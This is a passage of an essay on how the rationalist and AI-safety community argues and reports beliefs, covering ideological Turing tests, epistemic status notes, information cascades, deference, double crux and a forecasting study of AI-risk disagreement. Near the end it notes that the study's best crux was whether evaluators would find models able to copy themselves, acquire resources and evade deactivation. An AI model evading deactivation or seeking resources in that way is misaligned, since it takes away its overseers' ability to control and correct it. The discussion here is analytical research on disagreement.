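Bensinger also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2016 that steelmanning is not a tool for understanding or communication. As an example of proper use, Yudkowsky described someone who encounters the idea of human-level AI in a poor media article and needs to imagine a better argument. With a person he respects, he would offer a steelman only to show his own assumptions, and would be ready to hear that the original argument was the one that mattered.

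Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that people usually argue to learn about the world, and only incidentally about each other. He couldn't pass an ideological Turing test on Islam or extrasensory perception, and doesn't think this matters much given the time it would take to learn. He doesn't want his critics to have to pass a test on his views either, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. If a faulty criticism would be damaging once repaired, he learns nothing by refuting the faulty version. He adds that programmers improve a colleague's suggestion before adopting it so routinely that they have no name for it. Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, likewise values the practice as a way to get useful knowledge from other people.

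Bensinger still recommends steelmen for thinking of new ideas. Davis concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning produce something worse than the original, and says the ITT is the right remedy for them. One commenter on his post suggested using steelmanning for positions and the ITT for people, which seems about right. For a group worried about groupthink, the order in which it uses the two matters more than the choice between them. If members first show a sceptic that they understand the sceptic's view, they can then improve it and know which parts they have changed.

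In a later comment on his own post, Davis complained that the community had reversed its view of steelmanning on the authority of two people. Fixing an opponent's argument was accepted wisdom in 2008, but by 2017 Yudkowsky was reminding people that he and Karnofsky were both "on record" against it. The complaint isn't quite fair, because both men gave reasons, but a community trying to avoid deference should be uneasy about settling its rules of argument by authority.

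### Caplan's procedure

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed the test as a bet. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, thought the opposite was true of people with doctorates in social science. He proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

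The blind vote makes this a test. With six people in the room, voters guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor picked no more often than that would pass. Caplan set no pass mark and wanted only to compare scores. Ilya Somin (2011), in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, showed how much the blinding matters. When he tried to write as a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but they all knew beforehand that he was a libertarian.

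Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This conclusion is more doubtful, because a person can understand an argument perfectly and reject it out of self-interest or because of a mistake about some other fact. The rejection could be reasonable evidence when nothing else separates the people who reject the position from those who accept it.

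### Experiments with the test

Psychologists tried something similar in a 1972 study that Caplan describes on Econlib. Students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Other students then said whether they agreed with the statements for their own side, and rejected more of those written by opponents.

People in a more recent study were better at imitating the other side. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols, 2024) reports a 2019 experiment in which 902 Americans each wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and everyone was offered a bonus for convincing most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and could earn up to $4 for picking out the fakes. They did no better than chance, even with statements from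 their own party. A statistical model could tell real statements from fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so the two did differ in ways that readers missed.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used reasons instead of personal statements and set explicit pass marks. They asked 600 people in Britain for three arguments on each side of one topic (veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit). Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the arguments without knowing who wrote them. An argument written by an opponent passed the absolute mark if real supporters of the position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative mark if it scored at least as well as the average argument from a real supporter, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

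| Writers imitating the other side | Passed absolute mark | Passed relative mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against vaccination | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccination | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit Leavers | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit Remainers | 44% | 66% |

The two figures for vegans show how much the result depends on the pass mark. Non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.49 out of 7 on average. Rounding made the relative pass mark 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass by writing an argument that left non-vegans indifferent.

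The researchers also helped the imitators by putting every argument into the first person and cutting insults. One writer had described vaccine refusers as idiots who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a statement that the speaker would become magnetic. This editing gave writers whose contempt would have exposed them a better chance of passing. Brand and colleagues had expected people who read more about a topic, or discussed it more with opponents, to do better, but found no sign that they did. That is discouraging for a community that hopes long discussion will produce understanding.

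Imitators may find AI risk harder than party politics, where everyone has heard the slogans for years. Mastroianni and his co-authors note that participants in Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022) were poor at imitating the other side on Barack Obama's health care law. Passing may also be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked raters whether they agreed with a reason, not whether it was good, which favours reasons that many supporters share. Someone imitating an AI sceptic could pass by saying that companies exaggerate what their products can do, without understanding Narayanan and Kapoor at all. A test with follow-up questions, as Caplan proposed, would be much harder to pass that way.

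*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) examined whether taking the test changes anyone's mind, which neither of the other experiments did. The 203 participants, recruited through a university, argued about divisive policies such as abortion regulation. They either debated a partner in an anonymous chat or only wrote, and in each format some defended their own side and others the opposite one. Judges later decided who had the better argument and who was pretending, and a participant had to succeed on both counts to win.

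Arguing the opposite side moved people towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating. Some of this shift remained two to six weeks later. Debaters who had argued the opposite side also still felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. Writers had warmed more at first, but that effect was no longer detectable. The comparison between writing and debating is weak because the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions, and only 52 people wrote. How far people moved did not depend on whether the judges found them convincing.

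This contrasts with Nemeth's finding that listening to a devil's advocate left people more one-sided. Perhaps the person playing the part benefits more than the audience. But the shift in people's views doesn't in itself show that they weighed the arguments well. The researchers assigned sides at random, so people shifted whether or not the side they had to defend was the better one. People who disagree about AI risk have also managed to summarise each other's views without converging, so understanding an opponent needn't produce agreement.

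### Writing against one's own belief

A person can also argue against their own view without imitating anybody. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a way to do this in *Write your hypothetical apostasy* (2009). The exercise is for people who have promoted a cause for a long time. They get used to refuting objections and grow more confident with each success, without ever seriously reconsidering the view itself. Bostrom asked them to imagine that the world will be destroyed unless they write one page that convinces a jury their old view is wrong, though they never have to show the page to anyone.

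The exercise avoids much of the trouble with steelmanning, because believers know their own doubts and don't have to guess at a stranger's. Privacy also removes the risk to their reputation. The results from Gamba and colleagues give the exercise some indirect support, since writing alone was enough to shift opinions. However, a student's view on a policy is much easier to shift than commitment to a cause someone has worked on for years. Writing in private also doesn't help the rest of the group.

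In *A critique of effective altruism* (2013), Ben Kuhn, who ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard, set out to write a hypothetical apostasy from the movement. He warned readers that the harsh tone was an attempt to get into character and that he wasn't about to leave. Before publishing, he softened the piece because he thought more moderate and plausible criticisms would be more productive. After commenters pointed out that it didn't read like an apostasy, he added a note agreeing with them.

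Some of Kuhn's remaining criticisms were still sharp. He wrote that effective altruists were often "pretending to actually try", meaning that they picked a career or charity that seemed acceptable by the movement's standards and then stopped looking. He said they gave to global health because it had the best data, which didn't show that it was the best cause. He also said they came from similar backgrounds, ignored the history of comparable movements such as communism, and couldn't explain why the Gates Foundation had left such good opportunities for them to fund. He considered it a warning sign that nobody inside the movement had yet written a substantial critique.

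Yet in nearly all of this, Kuhn was asking effective altruists to be better at effective altruism. He called their principles an improvement on what most of society does, and his remedy was to add another principle, self-awareness. A real apostasy might have argued that trying to maximise the good is a mistake, or that the movement should disband. The milder criticisms may have been the true ones. They were also heard and answered, with written replies that included at least one counter-critique within days. But Bostrom had let writers keep the page private, whereas Kuhn was writing for people he meant to go on working with.

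## Epistemic status and independent impressions

Kuhn warned his readers how to take his essay before they started it. Rationalist writers customarily put such warnings in an epistemic status note at the head of a post, which takes a sentence or two to write. Like tracking independent impressions, the note should keep people from adopting one another's conclusions without knowing how little evidence supports them.

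### From belief tags to free text

The earliest epistemic status notes seem to be the ones the blogger muflax described in *Epistemic State* (2011). Tags such as "believed" let muflax keep old texts online without readers assuming that muflax still endorsed them. The essayist Gwern credits muflax with the idea in *About This Website*, and rates how likely a page's main ideas are to be right on a fixed scale of eight words, from "certain" to "impossible". The blogger Scott Alexander then replaced the scale with free text, and other rationalists followed him.

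Some readers disliked the change. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong give posts a standard field with options such as "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative". A commenter called quanticle complained that authors used free-text notes to show how witty they were (one note reads, in full, "Divine revelation"), and supported the plan on the condition that authors had to choose from a list.

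That example comes from *Epistemic status*, a 2022 explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The explainer says a good note covers the author's possible biases and qualifications, the effort that went into the post, who gave feedback, and the main reason the author believes the conclusion. Stating the main reason is especially useful to critics because most of the post may be about a different argument. An author might cite three studies but believe the claim because of a conversation with a professional, in which case refuting the studies wouldn't change the author's mind. Notes about experience can help too. One writer on security consulting disclosed a "sample size of five projects", so a reader who has worked on fifty knows to give their own impression more weight.

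In one variant, writers report how much effort they put into an idea instead of how confident they are in it. *Epistemic Effort*, a LessWrong post, suggests that writers consider setting a five-minute timer and trying to refute their own idea before they publish. Doing so could improve the post, whereas an ordinary epistemic status note only describes it.

### Open Philanthropy's fuller version

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote a guide to what Open Philanthropy called "reasoning transparency". He wanted readers to be able to answer "How should I update my view in response to this?" His three main recommendations are to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to say which considerations matter most, and to state how confident the author is in each major claim and why. He lists many kinds of support an author might have for a claim, including a careful reading of studies, a quick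 skim, an expert's opinion and a vague impression from conversations.

The guide's model is a GiveWell charity review with 125 endnotes, but Muehlhauser thinks most writers shouldn't go that far. He prefers signals that take little effort, such as writing "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim from someone else's review.

Several of his examples come from writing about AI:

- Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". (Transformative AI means, roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.) A reader who finds 10 percent far-fetched can ask whether the case for funding AI safety still works at 1 percent.
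- Muehlhauser's own 70 percent interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years, and he called it "unstable and uncertain". Anyone tempted to cite him in support of a particular date can see that he didn't have one.
- Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone could clearly build an advanced AI agent free of certain safety problems. It attributed this judgement to reading and "many informal conversations". A reader learns that there is no complete published argument to check. If the reader has been talking to the same people, the judgement also adds less evidence than it seems to.

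### How copying hides evidence

The theory of information cascades explains why it matters where a belief came from. Suppose the members of a group take turns saying whether a claim is true, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Each member has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. They hear the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. Everyone is rational and wants to be right.

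1. The first person can only go by their own evidence, so their opinion reveals it.
2. The second person either agrees, which gives one side a lead of two, or has conflicting evidence. In that case the two pieces of evidence cancel out. Assume that the second person then states what their own evidence suggests, which leaves the group tied.
3. After two matching opinions, the third person should agree with them even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one.
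4. The fourth person knows that the third would have agreed in any case and so learns nothing from the third opinion. The fourth person should therefore copy too, as should everyone afterwards.

Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts again from a tie. The group therefore settles on the truth with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent.

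Eleven people who vote without hearing one another get a correct majority about 92 percent of the time, and 51 people do so more than 99 percent of the time. In a cascade, the group is right 84 percent of the time however many people join, because those who copy others don't reveal their own evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) use a version in which people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin. The group is then right only about 75 percent of the time, which is barely better than asking one member.

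Stating a degree of confidence can prevent this. After two opinions in favour, a third person should be about 93 percent confident if their own evidence agrees and about 70 percent confident if it disagrees. They would vote yes in either case, but if they give the number, the fourth person can work out what their evidence was, and the group keeps learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that cascades generally don't form when people's reports can reflect small differences in their evidence.

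A coarse scale lacks this advantage and can even do harm. Suppose people may answer only "false", "half likely" or "true", and large errors are penalized much more than small ones. With evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, the first person does best to choose "half likely" whatever the evidence suggests. So does everyone else, so the group learns nothing. A label like "exploratory" could have a similar effect if almost every author chose it. Most of the dozen or so real notes in *Epistemic status* express a lot of uncertainty, and the post calls for more authors to commit themselves when they are confident.

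The order in which people speak also matters. If the first speaker is known to be even slightly better informed than the others, the second should defer at once, and the group ends up relying on one person's evidence. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority. That order is hard to enforce on a forum, where a famous researcher can post first.

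People in laboratories seem to copy less than the model predicts. Weizsäcker, in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled almost 30,000 decisions from 13 cascade experiments. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) replied that his method could find irrationality where there was none. If Weizsäcker is right, cascades should start later than in the model, after more evidence has come out. *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that people avoid copying because it makes them look unsure of their own analysis. That motive is presumably strong among rationalists, who admire independent thinking.

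### Reporting one belief and acting on another

Michael Aird set out the norm for independent impressions in *Independent impressions* (2021). An independent impression can reflect other people's arguments, but not the fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered belief also reflects that fact. Aird tries to keep track of both, to say which one he is reporting, and to base his decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

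Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. Three colleagues would each say 30 percent from their own evidence, but they respect the expert, so each averages the two figures and reports 55 percent. A newcomer who averages the four reported estimates gets about 61 percent, while the average of the four independent impressions is 42.5 percent. The newcomer has counted the expert once directly and three more times at half weight, so the expert's opinion makes up five eighths of the result instead of a quarter. The expert may deserve that much weight, and the newcomer can decide that openly if all four report their independent impressions.

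Aird gives an example from his own thinking about existential risk. He found it plausible that a permanent dystopia was more likely than human extinction and that the community should give such risks more attention. Few people who had studied the subject seemed to agree, so he moved partway towards their view and based his career decisions on the adjusted belief. He still sometimes reported his original impression, because he feared that the community would otherwise become too certain and too uniform in its views.

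Lewis (2017) makes a good case for deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of another equally qualified person. He imagines two equally able people who have shared all their arguments about whether a tree is an oak. One is 80 percent sure that it is, and the other is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would choose 60 percent, having no reason to favour either. Each of the two knows that the other is just as reliable, so they should do the same. Averaging also reduces error, and the average of ten independent guesses is typically about three times as accurate as a single guess. Lewis compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Pointing out that the experts are biased isn't enough to justify preferring the amateur's opinion, because the amateur must also be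 less biased than they are.

Philosophers still defend a version of this. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, notes that two randomly chosen philosophers would probably disagree on about half of the 100 questions in a large survey of the profession. A philosopher who is confident in their answers to most of them must therefore claim remarkable luck or talent. Philosophers also disagree about modesty, so a modest person should doubt that modesty is right, an awkward consequence that Christensen accepts.

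It is harder to say who the experts are in AI safety. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wondered whether far more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone asking about AI risk could consult machine-learning engineers, safety researchers, economists or professional forecasters, and the choice may largely determine the answer. Averaging expert opinions also works much less well when the experts got their opinions from one another.

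Lewis concedes that modesty can lead to double counting and even groupthink. If everyone deferred, nobody would look for evidence that the experts are wrong. His solution, much like Aird's, is to defer in action while publicly reporting one's "credence by my lights". He cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own economic theories but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

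This answers the objection that deference hides evidence, but it doesn't address what people choose to work on. A commenter on Aird's post argued that if all members acted on their own impressions, the community would spread its effort roughly in line with its combined evidence, but that if they all acted on similar adjusted beliefs, they might crowd into the most popular option. Aird replied that people differ in their skills, so someone suited to work that others value should often do it, and that the community can deliberately keep a mixed portfolio. Both points are reasonable, but somebody still has to try an unpopular research idea before there can be much evidence in its favour.

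The two beliefs are also hard to keep apart for long, because after years of hearing the same conclusion, people may no longer know what they would have thought without it. Another commenter suggested a division of labour, in which people whose main contribution is their opinions partly ignore what others believe, while people such as fund managers take others' beliefs fully into account. Anyone who tries this has to say which belief is which, because someone who announces a 10 percent risk but acts as though it were 40 percent will otherwise look dishonest.

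### What readers do with a label

Experiments on epistemic status notes are hard to find, but there is much research on the words they use. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

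The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from United Nations climate panel reports, which use "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Their estimates were closer when the number was printed beside the phrase. An epistemic status note that says "likely" probably needs a number too, and "speculative" is even less clear because it doesn't belong to any agreed scale.

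Authors who state their uncertainty precisely seem to lose little of their readers' trust. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, a numerical range around a statistic made people see the figure as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it. A vague verbal warning reduced trust more. In nine other experiments, with nearly 2,800 people in all, readers often found a statement less trustworthy when it included a claim of certainty than when it didn't mention certainty. These studies used short statements, so they don't show whether one cautious line can offset several thousand words of forceful argument.

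An epistemic status note may not reduce readers' deference to the author. *Epistemic status* warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite a note describing it as rough thoughts, especially when the author has some standing. The author may then feel that the note has dealt with the problem. A candid note might even increase deference by making the author look careful. Gwern's 2026 style guide calls for unhedged prose, with the fixed scale of words for probabilities. This makes the writing clear, but someone who quotes a single paragraph can easily omit the page's confidence tag.

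Defenders of the practice say it gets ideas published. Raemon was responding partly to an essay by Sarah Constantin, who had written more confidently than she felt. Some readers objected, and she said she found it harder to think while worrying about how modest she sounded. A separate note on epistemic status lets such a writer argue plainly and still be honest. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, the writer Devon Zuegel admits that the notes began as a hack for publishing half-baked ideas, and that readers then praised her for them. She still thinks the practice is honest and useful.

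An epistemic status label probably does shield its author, which may be good for a nervous dissenter. It becomes a problem when the author answers a sound objection by saying that the post was only speculative. A specific label is the best protection against this. Critics can see where the work is weak if the author writes "I spent five hours on this and read two of the nine papers", whereas "just rough thoughts" makes any criticism seem unfair.

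### How one probability hides ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability of AI catastrophe mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one bearing a star and two blank. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say one in three, based on the visible faces. But the three hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. The gap between those figures measures the person's ignorance.

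Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The implied probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. An expert who says 25 percent could therefore mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance.

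He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. It is mathematically possible that both groups saw equally strong evidence for catastrophe:

| Group | Certainty it will happen | Certainty it won't | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
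| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

If that were so, the groups would be wasting their time arguing about how AI might kill everyone, and should instead be discussing the evidence that it won't and how much anyone knows. But the figures are only an illustration, and Lohn thinks the groups also differed about the case for catastrophe. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

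Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Open Philanthropy's pair of figures, 10 percent with moderate robustness and 1 percent with high robustness, conveyed some of the same information. Lohn admits that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging odds, and that different rules for combining their answers can give strange and conflicting results. Probabilities also have an advantage, since forecasters can score them once the outcome is known, but that is little help with human extinction. The extra questions seem worth asking even if nobody does the mathematics, because two people who both say 25 percent may have very different reasons to listen to an objection.

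### When authors aren't free to be candid

Both norms assume that people write down what they believe. A junior researcher who is sure that a senior colleague's project is hopeless may call the criticism "low confidence" because that is safer, and readers can't tell this from honest doubt. Critics may also add caveats to get a hearing. Independent impressions have the same weakness, since anyone can present the consensus view as their own impression. A comment on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder pressure. The commenter wrote that it is hard to think independently about alignment "without feeling like a fool", and that more people should be brave enough to volunteer.

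The cascade model can help distinguish copying from fear. A small piece of public news can break a cascade, because everyone in it knows that it rests on only a little more evidence than their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishment, which is much harder to break. If opinion shifts quickly after a few people publish honest notes, the group was probably copying. People who privately agree with the notes but don't say so are more likely to be afraid of the consequences.

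## Finding the crux of a disagreement

Two people can report their independent impressions honestly and still not know why they disagree. The rationalists' best-known method for finding out is double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method and by 2017 considered it one of its most promising ideas to spread.

### How double crux works

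A double crux is a crux that both sides of a disagreement share. If two people disagree about a claim A, they look for another claim B that one of them believes and the other doesn't, and for which both accept two statements:

- if B, then A;
- if not B, then not A.

CFAR kept revising the details, but the method goes roughly like this:

1. Agree on what A means.
2. Each person lists the beliefs that support their view of A and would change it if they turned out to be wrong.
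3. Compare the lists and look for a belief B that the two people disagree about.
4. Each person imagines learning that they are wrong about B and checks whether they would really change their mind about A.
5. Leave A and discuss B. If B is still too vague to test, look for a crux C beneath it, and continue until there is something to look up or try out.

CFAR counted finding a shared crux as progress even if nobody had settled it, because the two people then agreed on what the disputed claim depended on. Both people have to accept that they might be wrong, trust each other's good faith, believe that the question has an answer and be curious about what it is.

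A policy researcher might think an AI company should delay its new model by six months, while an engineer at the company thinks it should release the model now. The researcher fears that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The engineer thinks it offers nothing dangerous that a search engine doesn't. Whether the model helps amateurs much more than a search engine is a double crux if the engineer would accept a delay on learning that it does, and the researcher would drop the demand on learning that it doesn't. They could then look for a narrower question that the company can test, such as whether novices with the model do much better on a harmless laboratory task than novices with a search engine.

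One reader of CFAR's explanation objected that the two conditions make A and B equivalent, so B can't explain A. But A and B are equivalent only for these two people, given their other beliefs. Someone who wanted a delay because of job losses could think the model poses no biosecurity risk and still disagree with the engineer.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look suspicious. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational agents with identical priors must hold identical probabilities if those probabilities and the agents' rationality are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end.

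For example, two researchers both think there is a 50 percent chance that a model is safe. Each then runs a different test that both know is right 70 percent of the time. One announces 70 percent and the other 30. Each can work out the other's test result from the number they announced. The two results cancel out, so both return to 50 percent without having discussed the tests.

Many philosophers doubt that we can learn much about real disputes from Aumann's agreement theorem, because people may not start with the same priors and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. If two thoughtful people still disagree after a long talk, the theorem implies only that at least one of its conditions has failed. Double crux is a way to look for the cause by exchanging reasons, which Aumann's agents never need to do. But if the two people started from different priors, they may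 not find any single piece of evidence that divides them.

### Why few people took it up

Gregory Lewis objected in 2017 that shared cruxes are rare because most considered beliefs rest on many considerations. Suppose the policy researcher has five independent reasons for a delay, and each doubles the odds that a delay is right. If the odds start out even, the five reasons together raise them to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. If the engineer completely refutes any one of them, the odds are still 16 to 1, or 94 percent, so none of the five is a crux. If the engineer also has several reasons, a crux that both people share is even less likely.

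A crux can also matter more to one side than the other. Lewis had bet against another researcher, Carl Shulman, on the quality of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI if he lost, but Shulman might reasonably keep his good opinion of it after losing, because of other evidence.

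Lewis preferred the way good philosophers argue. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view. They first discuss those that seem most likely to change someone's confidence, and move on when a topic stops being productive. A consideration needn't matter equally to both of them, and they often stop so someone can go and read. Lewis suspected that double crux owed its successes to its preconditions, such as a cooperative attitude, which would improve any discussion.

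The CFAR instructor who had recently done the most work on double crux agreed with much of this. The instructor had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly among CFAR's own staff. Most of its value came from smaller habits, such as asking what would change your own mind. Finding a crux for only one person was often useful enough.

The instructor disagreed that cruxes were so rare, because many reasons can depend on one hidden assumption. Someone may have a dozen good reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but none of them apply if that person is standing on the moon. In a real conversation about open borders, one person turned out to expect that the policy would bring hardly any more immigration than the current one, and the two settled that point with statistics and a rough calculation. If this is common, Lewis's many considerations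 are less independent than they look. The instructor thought double crux worked best when people with similar goals disagreed about what to do, which fits colleagues at an AI safety organisation better than it fits a believer and an outside sceptic.

People discussing double crux in 2017 gave mixed reports, and some wanted to see a public example. Raemon listed many possible prerequisites, including social skills and the ability to change one's mind. Lewis wondered what the technique would add for people who already had all of those. Members of a Chicago meetup tried it in pairs for about 15 minutes, with moderate success, before most of the conversations drifted. Another group later found that people defending invented positions went blank when they dug deeper. Contrived dissent in general has this weakness, because people can't discover what would change their mind about a view they don't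 hold.

One reader suspected that the crux itself did little, and that double crux helped mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. The same doubt applies to devil's advocacy, where the structure may help as much as the dissent. Controlled comparisons between double crux and ordinary careful conversation are hard to find, so the reader could be right.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

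A more thorough search for cruxes about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the scientific version of this method, in which opposing researchers jointly design decisive tests. The results are often modest even when the opponents can run an experiment. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent gave an answer too complicated to classify.

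The Forecasting Research Institute ran its project on AI in April and May 2023, after a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters had failed to change each other's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account of the project. A peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Risk Analysis*. Lohn took his figures of 0.1 and 25 percent from this study.

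The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, recruited partly through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

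Participants worked on the project for eight weeks. They debated on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

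A crux in this study was an event, usually one that would or wouldn't happen by 2030, that would change a participant's estimate of the risk. Participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of the risk if it happened, and the researchers used these to calculate the estimate if it didn't. This deals with one of Lewis's complaints, because an event can count as a partial crux without changing anyone's answer from yes to no. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each, and allotted about an hour to each of four questions.

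The two sides' estimates of the risk hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to a stronger response to AI risk from governments and the public since the release of GPT-4 that March. Of the other three, one had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. So the discussions changed at most three of the six estimates. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typing error.

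Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups listed these sceptical arguments: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. However, nobody judged the lists blind, as an ideological Turing test would require, and some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

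### Why a good crux settles so little

For at least half of the concerned participants, the best crux on the list was about as informative as this one, which Rosenberg and colleagues give as an illustration. A participant puts the risk at 25 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it does, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the present one:

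0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The possible changes to a person's estimate, weighted by their probability, must average out to zero, because anyone who expected to end up with a higher estimate on average should raise it now. A large change in one direction must therefore be unlikely, or else an equally large change must be possible in the other direction.

There is an 80 percent chance that the participant's estimate will rise by 4.7 points, moving further from the sceptics, rather than fall to 6.2 percent. Even after the fall, the estimate would be about fifty times the sceptics' median. The answer also removes little uncertainty. If a coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, a 25 percent risk has 0.81 bits, and an average of 0.77 bits remains once the participant knows whether the event happened. The answer therefore gives the participant only about 5 percent of the information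 they would get from finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The same arithmetic limits the sceptics even more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next-best question did so for only seven.

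For a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the numbers were as follows:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
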